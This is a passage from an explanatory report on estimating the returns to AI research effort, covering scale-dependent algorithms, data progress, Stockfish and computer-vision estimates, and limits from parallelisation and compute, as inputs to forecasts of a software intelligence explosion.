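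A second change also helps more at larger scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in the 2022 Chinchilla paper that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. The earlier advice did little harm in small models and much more in large ones. The gains below are extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute.

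| Change | Gain in A | Share of total gain, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The total is equivalent to 2.1-fold a year and is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, tokenizers (the rules that split text into units) and many small innovations may account for the rest. For a very small training run of $10^{16}$ operations, progress over a decade could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain Moore's law would bring over the same time.

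The difference in exponents is well established within the tested range, but the total gain is not. The LSTM runs stop near $10^{17}$ operations, and the 2023 figure is for $1.3 \times 10^{22}$, about five orders of magnitude more. If the gap between the exponents is a quarter smaller or larger, with the fitted curve held in place at $10^{16}$ operations, the total becomes 485-fold or 35,860-fold. In either case, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain. LSTMs might also scale better if they received the years of tuning that Transformers have had.

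The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues could not have settled the question, because in their tests, equations whose exponents differ or change over time predicted held-out data almost as well as the equation they chose.

Scale dependence also makes the measured growth rate depend on the baseline. Suppose a developer discovers nothing new and trains the same modern design, a Transformer with an efficient feature called mixture of experts, with more compute every year. Its efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 per cent a year, but its efficiency relative to a Transformer without the feature stays at 2-fold, which is zero growth.

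### What would happen if compute stopped growing

The usual calculation, $C = A \cdot T$, lets better algorithms raise capability C without limit at any level of compute. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative:

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

Here, better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by compute. With compute T at 10, raising algorithm quality A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, to 100 or to a million, adds nothing, because capability cannot exceed $T^2$. If A is already above 40 and the developer quadruples compute to 40, capability rises 16-fold, to 1,600.

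Applying the usual formula, A = C/T, to this history would show A rising from 10 to 40. The whole increase would look like algorithmic progress, although it came from chips. In this model, automated researchers could develop many excellent algorithms and see little benefit until new data centres opened.

Cunningham and colleagues do not claim that AI follows this equation, and they offer another explanation for the same experimental results. Researchers may have looked mainly for methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute were limited for a long time, they might develop methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this kind of shift in research directed technical change.

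The two readings fit the past equally well, because compute grew throughout. They have different implications for a world where total compute stays constant, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) identifies as the case of ultimate interest. The 700-fold fall in the time needed to match GPT-2 lends some support to the rival reading, since it shows large savings at a fixed level of capability that is now modest. But some of that fall came from discoveries researchers made while pursuing larger models, so it does not show how fast they would progress without larger models to test ideas on.

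### Whether the progress is in algorithms or data

When software progress is measured as whatever compute doesn't explain, it also includes better training data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that data accounts for a large fraction of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. In his experience, few recent changes to the algorithms had a massive impact. The main exceptions were reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check and an extra training stage between pretraining and post-training, both of which depend on suitable datasets. Developers have also moved from raw web pages to filtered and often synthetic text, and they pay specialist suppliers large sums for it. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion.

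In September 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published an experiment on this question, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a representative public model design and text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of the two. At a budget of $10^{19}$ operations, the newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency and the newer designs gave 3.7-fold. Together they raised A 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so here too the improvements overlap.

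The experiment supports Millidge for small models, but his case may be weaker for large ones. Poor text does less harm to a large model, which has more capacity to spare. Aggressive filtering also leaves too little text for a large model, which then has to train on the same material many times. The tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions. Many improvements in model design were valuable because they let developers train on huge clusters without failures, and an experiment at $10^{19}$ operations cannot detect that benefit.

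Data and scale can both be part of the explanation. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so their experiments could not detect gains from data. Ho points out that capabilities improved over the year before his article without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. But he is not sure that data is enough, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast growth.

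If data is the main source of progress, future progress depends on the kind of data work involved. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much better a selection can get. But the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested to them that AI systems could choose data by trial and error. It may also be easier to create more exercises for reinforcement learning than more web text.

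### How these problems bias estimates of r

Since r is the growth rate of A divided by that of research effort, an error in either rate carries over to r.

| Problem | Likely bias in r |
|---|---|
| The estimate of A leaves out post-training | Too low |
| It misses innovations that save time or make large training runs possible, but do not save compute | Too low |
| It credits researchers with gains that came from larger training runs | Too high |
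| It counts distillation as progress at the frontier | Too high |
| Developers tuned their models to the benchmarks | Too high |
| The count of effort leaves out paid data work that grew faster than the rest | Too high |
| The fit ignores differences in method between developers | Either direction |

The two largest corrections partly offset each other. If effort triples every year, r is 1 when A grows 3-fold a year and ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, when A grows 10-fold. Ho expects such a revision to raise r "several-fold", but it only doubles r if the growth of effort stays the same.

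An unchanged modern design gains an estimated 63 per cent a year on LSTMs as compute grows. Removing that gain from a yearly tripling leaves 1.84-fold growth and an r of 0.56. Removing it from tenfold growth leaves 6.1-fold growth and an r of 1.65. These figures are illustrations, since the 63 per cent comes from an extrapolation and applies only to pretraining. Still, the reductions are large enough to matter for the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. Removing the full 63 per cent would be too much if researchers could shift their work to small training runs when compute is scarce.

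## Estimating the returns to research from past AI progress

To estimate r from the growth of A, forecasters need a measure of research effort over the same years and a method for relating the two. Published estimates of r for software range from about 0.8 to 4. Several use only one pair of growth rates, and the choice of what to count as effort can double the estimate.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

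In steady growth, A grows r times as fast as effort, so the quickest way to estimate r is to divide A's growth rate by that of effort. In computer vision, A doubled every 9 months between 2012 and 2022, while the number of authors publishing in the field doubled about every 13 months. The ratio of the doubling times gives an r of about 1.45.

Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and consider it good enough for back-of-the-envelope calculations. It needs only two averages, but it treats the whole history as steady growth unaffected by luck. The ratio can be far off if A is still approaching its steady path, especially when λ is small, because A then approaches it slowly.

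A delay between research and its results does not bias the estimate of r as long as effort grows at a constant rate. If progress depends on the effort of two years ago, that earlier effort is always the same fraction of today's, so the delay changes only the constant θ. But if effort has recently accelerated, today's progress reflects the slower growth of earlier years, and dividing the rate of progress by the current growth rate of effort gives an r that is too low.

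### Why steady growth reveals only the ratio

Suppose that A and effort E both start at 1 and triple every year, and that θ is ln 3. If λ and β are both 1, the growth rate of A is ln 3 times E/A. If both are 0.4, it is ln 3 times (E/A) to the power 0.4. Since E/A stays at 1, A triples every year under both versions of the equation. Both therefore fit the data equally well, and no statistical method can distinguish them, however many years of data we collect.

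To tell them apart, we need research effort to depart from its steady growth, for example by doubling overnight and then continuing to triple every year from the new level.

| Time after the doubling | A relative to its old trend, λ = β = 1 | A relative to its old trend, λ = β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.67 | 1.31 |
| 2 years | 1.89 | 1.53 |
| 3 years | 1.96 | 1.69 |
| Long run | 2 | 2 |

In the first year A grows fivefold in one case and 3.9-fold in the other, instead of threefold. In the long run it ends up at twice its old trend in both cases, because r is 1 in both. So we can estimate λ only from the first few years after the change, and only if we measure A often and accurately. If results took a year to appear without our knowing, the first year would show no response, and we would wrongly conclude that λ is close to zero.

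Real effort series always fluctuate a little, but how much they fluctuate matters. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb that if the logarithms of A and effort have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of observations for separating λ from β is multiplied by 1 − ρ². A hundred observations therefore count as 19 when the correlation is 0.9, and as about two when it is 0.99.

### Regression and models of luck

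When A and effort do move irregularly, a regression can estimate both exponents at once. Taking logarithms turns the Jones equation into a sum:

$$\log g_t = \log \theta - \beta \log A_t + \lambda \log E_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the average growth rate over a short period and $\varepsilon_t$ is luck. Luck in this equation multiplies the growth rate, so it can speed progress up or slow it down but never reverse it. The method therefore fails if A ever falls or stands still, because the growth rate is then negative or zero and has no logarithm. US productivity, for example, fell between 1976 and 1983. Longer periods can average out such declines, but effort then varies more within each period, which makes the approximation inaccurate.

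A more flexible approach is to write down a complete random process for A and find the exponents that make the observed history most probable (maximum likelihood estimation). Such a process can allow for setbacks and sudden jumps, but the researcher must also decide how luck depends on effort. Suppose λ is 1 and a field quadruples its effort, so that expected progress quadruples. If each unit of effort has its own luck, good and bad outcomes partly cancel and the random variation only doubles, assuming the luck follows a bell curve. If all the effort at one time shares the same luck, perhaps because everyone is pursuing the same idea, the variation quadruples too.

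Theory gives little guidance on which is right, but Erdil and colleagues report that the choice substantially affects the estimates of λ, β and r. For chess and US productivity, they used a version in which luck also depends on how difficult further progress has become. All their equations relate progress to effort in the same period, with no delay.

### Computer chess

Stockfish, the open-source chess engine, has the best data of any software studied this way. Its developers measure the gain in playing strength from each new version, which gives 255 observations of A between 2013 and 2024. About 99 Elo points count as one doubling of A. As a proxy for effort, Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes. That number varied enough for them to estimate the exponents separately.

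| | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 |

The standard error implies a 90 per cent interval for r of roughly 0.58 to 1.07, so the data do not rule out a value of 1. They do suggest that effort matters. If λ were zero, adding effort to the model would improve the fit this much about 0.4 per cent of the time. The researchers also fitted the model to the first 80 per cent of the observations and tested it on the rest. The later observations were about 16 times as probable under the model with effort as under the model without it, a modest advantage.

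The naive method does badly for Stockfish. The engine's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. With the fitted exponents, steady growth would be only about 19 per cent a year, so Stockfish was improving much faster than the growth in testing could sustain in the long run. Near the steady path, half of any remaining gap takes about eight years to close. Part of the difference may also come from a jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions. The ratio treats this jump as ordinary growth spread over the whole period, while the fitted model can treat it as rare good luck.

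The fit does not establish causation. People may run more tests when the project looks promising, in which case the promise drives both series. Economists usually deal with this by finding something that changes effort for unrelated reasons, but the researchers found nothing suitable. They note the bias could go in either direction.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives chess more weight than any other software field because of the quality of its data. That is statistically reasonable, but a chess engine is one narrow program. The Fishtest data also measure the number of experiments rather than the number of people, so the λ of 0.39 describes how progress responds to more testing. A company that hires more researchers might see a different response.

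### Fields with a single growth rate

For most software, researchers know only the average growth of A over a decade or two. That is one observation for an equation with four unknowns: θ, β, λ and how large a part luck plays. Erdil and colleagues therefore use Bayesian estimation. They start with a prior, a spread of values they consider possible before looking at the data, and then give more weight to the combinations that predict the observed growth well.

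Their deliberately vague prior puts λ and β each between 0.08 and 12.7 with 90 per cent probability, which leaves r anywhere between 0.03 and 37.5. They use the number of authors on relevant papers in OpenAlex, a database of publications, as a proxy for effort.

| Field | A doubles every | Authors double about every | Naive r | Bayesian r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
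| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as a factory's cheapest production schedule, under fixed limits. For reinforcement learning, A measures how few attempts a system needs to learn a task.

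One observation greatly narrows the range for r, but the central values are not very informative. Each lies between the naive ratio and 1, the middle of the prior. The prior also treats steady growth as the typical case, which is what the naive method assumes. The main benefit of the Bayesian method here is an explicit range of uncertainty, but that range holds only if the model and the author counts are right, and one observation is not enough to test either.

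The separate exponents deserve even less trust. The central values of λ in these four fields range from 1.26 to 2.14, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They hope the ratio of the two exponents is still about right even when the exponents themselves are not.

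Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and the measure of progress for SAT solvers is the weakest of the four. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time by combining a study's finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware with the traditional two-year doubling of hardware under Moore's law.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, extends the comparison to algorithms of all kinds. A survey of many families of algorithms found a median improvement of 28 per cent a year on large problems. Between 1970 and 2014, programming jobs in the United States grew about 12-fold and computer science degrees 20- to 25-fold, or roughly 7 per cent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4, which Eth and Davidson take with "an especially large grain of salt".

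The proxy for effort is very loose, because most programmers do not invent algorithms. Close to half of the algorithm families in the survey hardly improved, and for those r would be near zero. Researchers estimate r mainly in fields where someone thought progress worth measuring, so the other published estimates may be higher than the value for a typical field.

### Language models

Ho and Whitfill applied the same Bayesian method to language models, using the number of papers on deep learning and language processing as the proxy for effort. They repeated the analysis for computer vision and reinforcement learning. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) both include 1.

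They then tried a more direct measure of effort, the staff and computing power of OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. This requires a way to add people to chips. If ε is the elasticity of effort with respect to compute, and the rest of the weight falls on people, steady growth gives

$$r = \frac{g_A}{\varepsilon\, g_K + (1 - \varepsilon)\, g_L}$$

where $g_K$ is the growth rate of compute and $g_L$ that of staff. Ho and Whitfill put $g_K$ at 1.3 and $g_L$ at 0.85, which means that compute grew 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold. With their central value of 0.67 for ε, total effort grew at a rate of 1.15, or about 3.2-fold a year. They take $g_A$ to be 1.1, the familiar tripling. The formula then yields an r of about 0.96.

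Cunningham and colleagues use a similar method and get a value of roughly 1, from threefold growth in both A and effort. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both calculations use the same threefold estimate for A. The difference between Ho and Whitfill's own two results for language models is more important. They get 1.9 when they count papers and half that when they count OpenAI's inputs.

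### What the counts of effort leave out

Papers are a poor record of research in companies, where many people train models and never publish. If companies publish a shrinking share of their work, the number of papers grows more slowly than research effort, and the estimate of r is too high. Staff counts leave out the part of the research that AI systems now do. Chan and colleagues say better estimates of r will require data on how companies divide their research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers.

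Any count of research effort can also miss ideas that come from outside the field or company it measures. Transformers, for example, rely on residual connections, shortcuts that carry a signal past part of the network. These owe much to earlier work in computer vision, which a count of language papers leaves out. Similarly, a count of OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out the academic research the company draws on. These gaps are hard to fill, because most vision papers have nothing to do with language models, and nobody knows how much academic computing power went into research each year.

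Ho and Whitfill expect a broader count to raise r, since academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies. If total relevant effort had grown twofold a year instead of 3.2-fold, the same tripling of A would give an r of 1.6. But they add that ideas from outside the companies may contribute less than you would expect from their number, because nobody has shown that these ideas work at the scale of the largest models.

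The measure of A affects r just as much. Ho and Whitfill have only an average growth rate for A and assume that progress was constant, although reasoning models may have accelerated it. If A grew tenfold, which is Ho's later guess for all training, r is 2 with OpenAI's inputs and 3.3 with the broader count. The published intervals omit this kind of uncertainty because they take the measures of effort as given.

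### Progress that came with growing compute

A count of authors or papers also leaves out the computing power used for experiments, which can change the estimate of r. With OpenAI's figures, r is 1.3 if we count only staff and 0.96 if we also count compute.

Forecasters face a harder problem when they use r to predict what would happen if AI systems multiplied the supply of research labour while the stock of chips stayed the same. Ho and Whitfill consider a standard assumption in economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which effort equals $K^{\varepsilon} L^{1-\varepsilon}$, where K is chips and L is labour. If ε is two thirds, doubling the labour raises total effort by only 26 per cent. Progress then speeds itself up only if (1 − ε)r, which is a third of r, exceeds 1. That value is about 0.32 for OpenAI and between 0.4 and 0.63 for their estimates from paper counts.

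The size of this reduction depends on ε, which they infer from spending. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute made up 59 per cent of the total. Counting only research staff and including their equity raises compute's share to about 75 per cent. Spending shares equal elasticities only in competitive markets, and it is doubtful that the market for AI chips is competitive. Within this range, the reduced value for OpenAI is between 0.23 and 0.40. For it to reach 1 at the central value of ε, A would have had to grow more than 30-fold a year.

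Compute also seems to play a large role in computer vision research. *Economic Impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) estimates how researchers and computing power combine to produce progress on two vision tasks, and finds that this research depends more heavily on capital, here meaning computing power, than traditional research does. Epoch AI adds that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, possibly because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms.

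Forethought has several replies. As algorithms become more efficient, each experiment needs less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Many automated researchers could plan experiments more carefully, catch mistakes before an experiment runs, and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could also work on prompting and the software around a model, which need little compute.

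The first reply is the most important, and it depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. If experiments at a fixed capability level are enough, such as training another model as good as GPT-3, every doubling of A doubles the number of experiments the same chips can run. Compute for experiments then effectively grows along with research labour, and the cut to a third no longer applies. If an experiment is informative only when it uses about as much compute as the largest training runs, better algorithms make the resulting models more capable but don't let the chips run more experiments. Forecasters cannot use historical values of r to tell which case holds, because researchers had more compute every year.

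### Training efficiency as a stand-in for better software

The estimates for vision, language models and reinforcement learning measure how efficiently systems train or learn. Once AI systems do the research, how efficiently they run matters more, and the chess estimate comes closer to measuring that.

For image recognition, the compute needed for training and for running systems fell at almost the same rate. Training compute fell 44-fold between AlexNet and 2019, halving every 16 months, and Forethought cites an OpenAI figure of 15 months for the compute needed to run such systems. The evidence for language models is weaker. The price of running a model of given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, compared with about 8 months for training compute. But prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper or profit margins shrink, so Eth and Davidson estimate a halving time of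 about 6 months for both training and running compute. On that estimate, A quadruples every year instead of tripling, which would raise r by about a quarter.

Much of software progress hardly shows up in efficiency figures. When OpenAI turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT, the model became far more useful, but nobody has a good way to express the change as a saving in compute. Developers can also use a gain in training efficiency to train a more capable model with the same compute. Eth and Davidson consider new capabilities much more important than efficiency itself. They estimate that counting new capabilities might double r, and that better post-training and running models faster might double it again.

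Ho and Whitfill are less sure of the direction. If we measure output as intelligence instead of efficiency, it has plausibly grown much more slowly, and r would be lower. But a slightly more intelligent researcher may accomplish as much as many ordinary ones, which would push r back up. They point out that very little data exists on how intelligence translates into research output.

### From raw estimates to an adjusted value

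Forecasters estimating r for automated research have to adjust the raw estimates for all these problems. Forethought starts with the historical data, adds capabilities and post-training, and reaches a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of hardware.

Davidson has also made the adjustments one at a time, starting from the estimate for computer vision.

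| Step | Change | r after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, training efficiency | – | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training improvements | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| No new scale of hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns diminish faster as software matures | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

Davidson doubles the estimate to account for capabilities because he assumes that training a model with twice the effective compute is as useful as two doublings in running efficiency. Small machine learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings and studies of human productivity about 2.5, and he gave more weight to the experiments. The next two factors, for post-training and for experiment compute, are his own judgements.

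The factor of 9/16 adjusts for a benefit that researchers would lose if hardware stopped growing. Each new scale of hardware has let them try ideas that nobody could test before, and some of those ideas were easy to find. The AlexNet comparison, which holds capability fixed, gives a doubling time of 16 months for A, while Epoch AI's method gives 9 months. Davidson attributes the whole difference to the growing scale of hardware, which is questionable because the two studies also used different methods and covered different years.

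For the last step, he assumes that software could improve by about ten more orders of magnitude before it reaches physical limits, and that r falls evenly from 1.7 to zero along the way, or by 0.17 per order of magnitude. His deduction of 0.5 therefore corresponds to about three orders of magnitude, or six years at the measured pace of pretraining. The deduction adjusts r for the state of software around 2030, so his figure for the present would be 1.7.

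Davidson puts a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around the final value and spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which implies a probability of about 58 per cent that r is above 1. The final value is sensitive to individual steps in the estimate. It would be about 0.6 without the doubling for capabilities, and about 2.1 without the adjustment for the scale of hardware.

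## What more researchers and more compute each add

A company that doubles its research staff this month, or its stock of chips, changes one input all at once. What it gains depends on λ, which steady growth cannot reveal, and on how people and experiment compute work together. If the two combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, the Jones equation becomes

$$g = \theta A^{-\beta}\left(K^{\varepsilon}L^{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{\lambda}$$

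where K is experiment compute, L is research labour and ε is the weight on compute. One per cent more of both inputs raises g by λ per cent. One per cent more researchers sharing the same chips raises it by only λ(1 − ε) per cent. If λ is 0.75 and ε is two thirds, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by 19 per cent, while doubling researchers and chips together speeds it up by 68 per cent.

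### Published values of λ

Forecasters use values of λ from 0.14 to 1.4, partly because they apply the exponent to different inputs.

| Source | λ | Input | Immediate effect of doubling that input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | 0.14 | Research spending | +10% |
| GATE | 0.4 | Research labour | +32% |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 0.75 | All research effort | +68% |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.40 (average) | Researchers, judged by papers | +164% |

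Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation of how AI automation might affect the world economy. Its two values come from one estimate, the exponent of about 0.4 that Erdil and colleagues found for the chess engine Stockfish. The simulation measures research effort in dollars, however, and Epoch AI assumes that 1 per cent more spending adds only 0.35 per cent to research labour. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.35 gives 0.14, the default value. (The parameter table prints the default and the lower bound, 0.0625, in each other's place.)

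The smaller number is the right one for questions about budgets, presumably because some of the extra money goes into higher pay. It would be too low for AI systems doing research, since additional copies don't drive up wages, though a rush for chips could make the copies more expensive to run. Epoch AI describes the 0.4 as a return to human labour, but the Stockfish data are counts of tests, not people.

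MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use the value of 0.75 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where they examine how far AI researchers could speed up technology in general. At this value, a hundredfold increase in research effort has the same effect as making the existing researchers work about 30 times faster. They take the value from a variant calculation by Bloom and colleagues and add that other work gives some evidence for a λ above 0.5. They also cite Ekerdt and Wu's finding that about half of the apparent crowding in past data comes from a decline in the average ability of researchers. For identical copies of an AI system, λ should therefore be closer to 1. Halving the gap between 0.75 and 1 would raise it to about 0.88.

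Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combine the effects of crowding and scarce compute into a single exponent, p = λ(1 − ε). They consider a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Based on surveys of AI researchers, lists of specific gains and a simple Cobb-Douglas calculation, they expect software progress to become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. The median implies an exponent of 0.31 (900^0.31 ≈ 8), and the ends of the range imply 0.10 and 0.51. Part of the added labour comes from faster thinking, which causes no crowding, so the exponent for headcount alone should be lower.

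These figures are closer together than the table suggests. With compute fixed, a λ of 0.75 and a labour weight between a third and a half give an exponent of 0.25 to 0.38, near the 0.31 implied by Davidson and Houlden's median. The agreement is not strong evidence, because all of these numbers depend heavily on judgement.

### Why some estimates exceed 1

Ho and Whitfill's average λ of 1.40 would mean that a hundred times as many researchers make progress 631 times as fast. If a second team never duplicates the first team's work or delays it, the rate of progress doubles and λ is 1. Crowding can only lower λ from there. For λ to exceed 1, the second team has to make the first more productive, by more than the two lose through duplication and waiting.

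This can happen in small groups, because colleagues can specialise and a good software tool helps everyone who uses it. Epoch AI calls a λ above 1 a network effect. Such an effect is much less plausible in a field that already has thousands of researchers and plenty of shared tools.

A simpler explanation is the estimation method. Ho and Whitfill's Bayesian method starts from a prior centred on 1 for both λ and β, and a single average growth rate mainly restricts their ratio, r = λ/β. On a logarithmic scale, the pair with that ratio closest to the centre of the prior is λ = √r and β = 1/√r. Their central estimate of r for language models is 1.9, which gives a λ of 1.38. A field with an r above 1 therefore tends to get a λ estimate above 1 even if the data contain no information about crowding.

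Leaving out compute could also inflate the estimate of λ. OpenAI's staff grew at a rate of 0.85 a year, while its total research effort, including compute, grew at 1.15. If the true λ were 1, an analyst who counted only staff would estimate it at about 1.35. People also tend to move into promising fields, which could inflate the estimate too. An estimate of 1.40 is therefore a poor reason to expect increasing returns from hiring.

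### Limits to working in parallel

Any constant λ above zero implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. With a λ of 0.75, and if research got no harder, about two million times today's effort would compress a year of progress into ten minutes. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, rejects this implication in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an article summarising his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

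His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds, each starting only after the last had finished. An accurate simulator might let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to build it first.

Trammell therefore adds a third input, *parallelisation technology*, which covers everything that helps people or machines divide up research, carry it out side by side and put the results together. One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Effective research input is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw effort or the technology for using it in parallel. A simple way to write this in the notation of the Jones equation is

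$$g = \theta A^{-\beta}\,\min(E, P)^{\lambda}$$

where P is the largest amount of effort that can do useful work at the same time. While E is below P, this is the ordinary equation. Once E exceeds P, the elasticity of progress with respect to effort drops from λ to zero, and even unlimited labour yields a finite growth rate. The ceiling isn't permanent, because research can raise P.

MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a gentler alternative in a footnote that credits Trammell with the idea. Suppose researchers first divide up the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel, so that each addition to the workforce finds less to do. Growth could then depend on the logarithm of effort:

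$$g = \theta \ln E$$

They choose the unit of effort so that the elasticity is 0.75 today. It falls to 0.28 after a tenfold increase in effort and to 0.06 after a ten-million-fold increase. The next table compares the three assumptions, leaving out rising difficulty. Purely for illustration, it sets Trammell's ceiling at 100 times today's effort.

| Effort relative to today | Speed of progress, constant λ of 0.75 | Speed, logarithmic | Speed, ceiling at 100 |
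|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 32 | 4.5 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 7.9 | 32 |
| 10 million | 178,000 | 13 | 32 |

All three give similar results for a small increase in effort, so today's data would hardly distinguish them, but they differ by a factor of more than 10,000 in the last row. That row shows ten-million-fold growth, which is MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative projection for AI research effort in the decade after AI matches human researchers. They argue that technology would then advance at least ten times as fast as now. They concede that the case "no longer seems clear" with the logarithm, especially once rising difficulty is added back.

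Trammell's ceiling also changes the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that E rises in proportion to A, and suppose that P rises in proportion to $A^{\kappa}$. When the ceiling binds, g is proportional to $A^{\lambda\kappa-\beta}$. The exponent is positive only if κ is greater than β/λ, which is 1/r. If r is above 1, this gives the three cases that Trammell distinguishes:

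- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research effort (κ of 1 or more), the ceiling never matters for long and progress accelerates as in the standard model.
- If it improves more slowly than effort but fast enough to outpace rising difficulty (κ between 1/r and 1), progress still accelerates, but less sharply.
- If it improves only fast enough to offset rising difficulty (κ equal to 1/r), automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth then stays exponential.

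With an r of 1.2, for instance, a tenfold rise in A must raise the ceiling at least 6.8-fold to keep growth from slowing. Acceleration on fixed computing power therefore still requires an r above 1, but that alone is no longer enough. Past data are unlikely to show whether the ceiling rises that much. Trammell thinks that a lack of people and money usually held research back more than a lack of ways to use them. If so, most past data come from below the ceiling.

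The ceiling for AI research would depend partly on how fast experiments can run. A training run includes many calculations that need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each run. Trying every possible model at once is infeasible, because even if each parameter were a single binary digit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings.

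Coordination is the other constraint. A million AI researchers are useful only if they form different plans, learn from one another and combine their results. Unlike a new human colleague, a new copy of an AI can start with everything an existing copy knows. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers that can work together. But copies of one model currently make highly correlated mistakes, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

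The argument applies to the number of researchers, and AI could speed up research in other ways. Individual systems could develop better judgement about which ideas to try, or developers could make them more varied than a human team. A convincing estimate of P would need an experiment that Trammell proposes, in which ever larger groups of AI agents work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and their progress is measured over a fixed period. Fixing the period and the starting point helps to separate the effect of crowding from that of rising difficulty. Trammell also suggests studying past improvements to such a model. If the improvements work independently of one another, researchers could have found them simultaneously, but if each depends on the last, researchers probably had to find them in sequence.

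### Whether researchers can replace compute

Even perfectly coordinated researchers need chips to test their ideas. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how well extra labour can make up for a lack of compute. Economists often combine two inputs in a function that keeps σ constant:

$$F(K,L) = \left(\varepsilon K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\varepsilon)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

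F is total research effort. As σ approaches 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is 0, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and engines. The table shows how total effort changes as labour grows and compute stays constant, starting from one unit of each with equal weights.

| Labour | Effort, σ = 0.5 | Effort, σ = 1 | Effort, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
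| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

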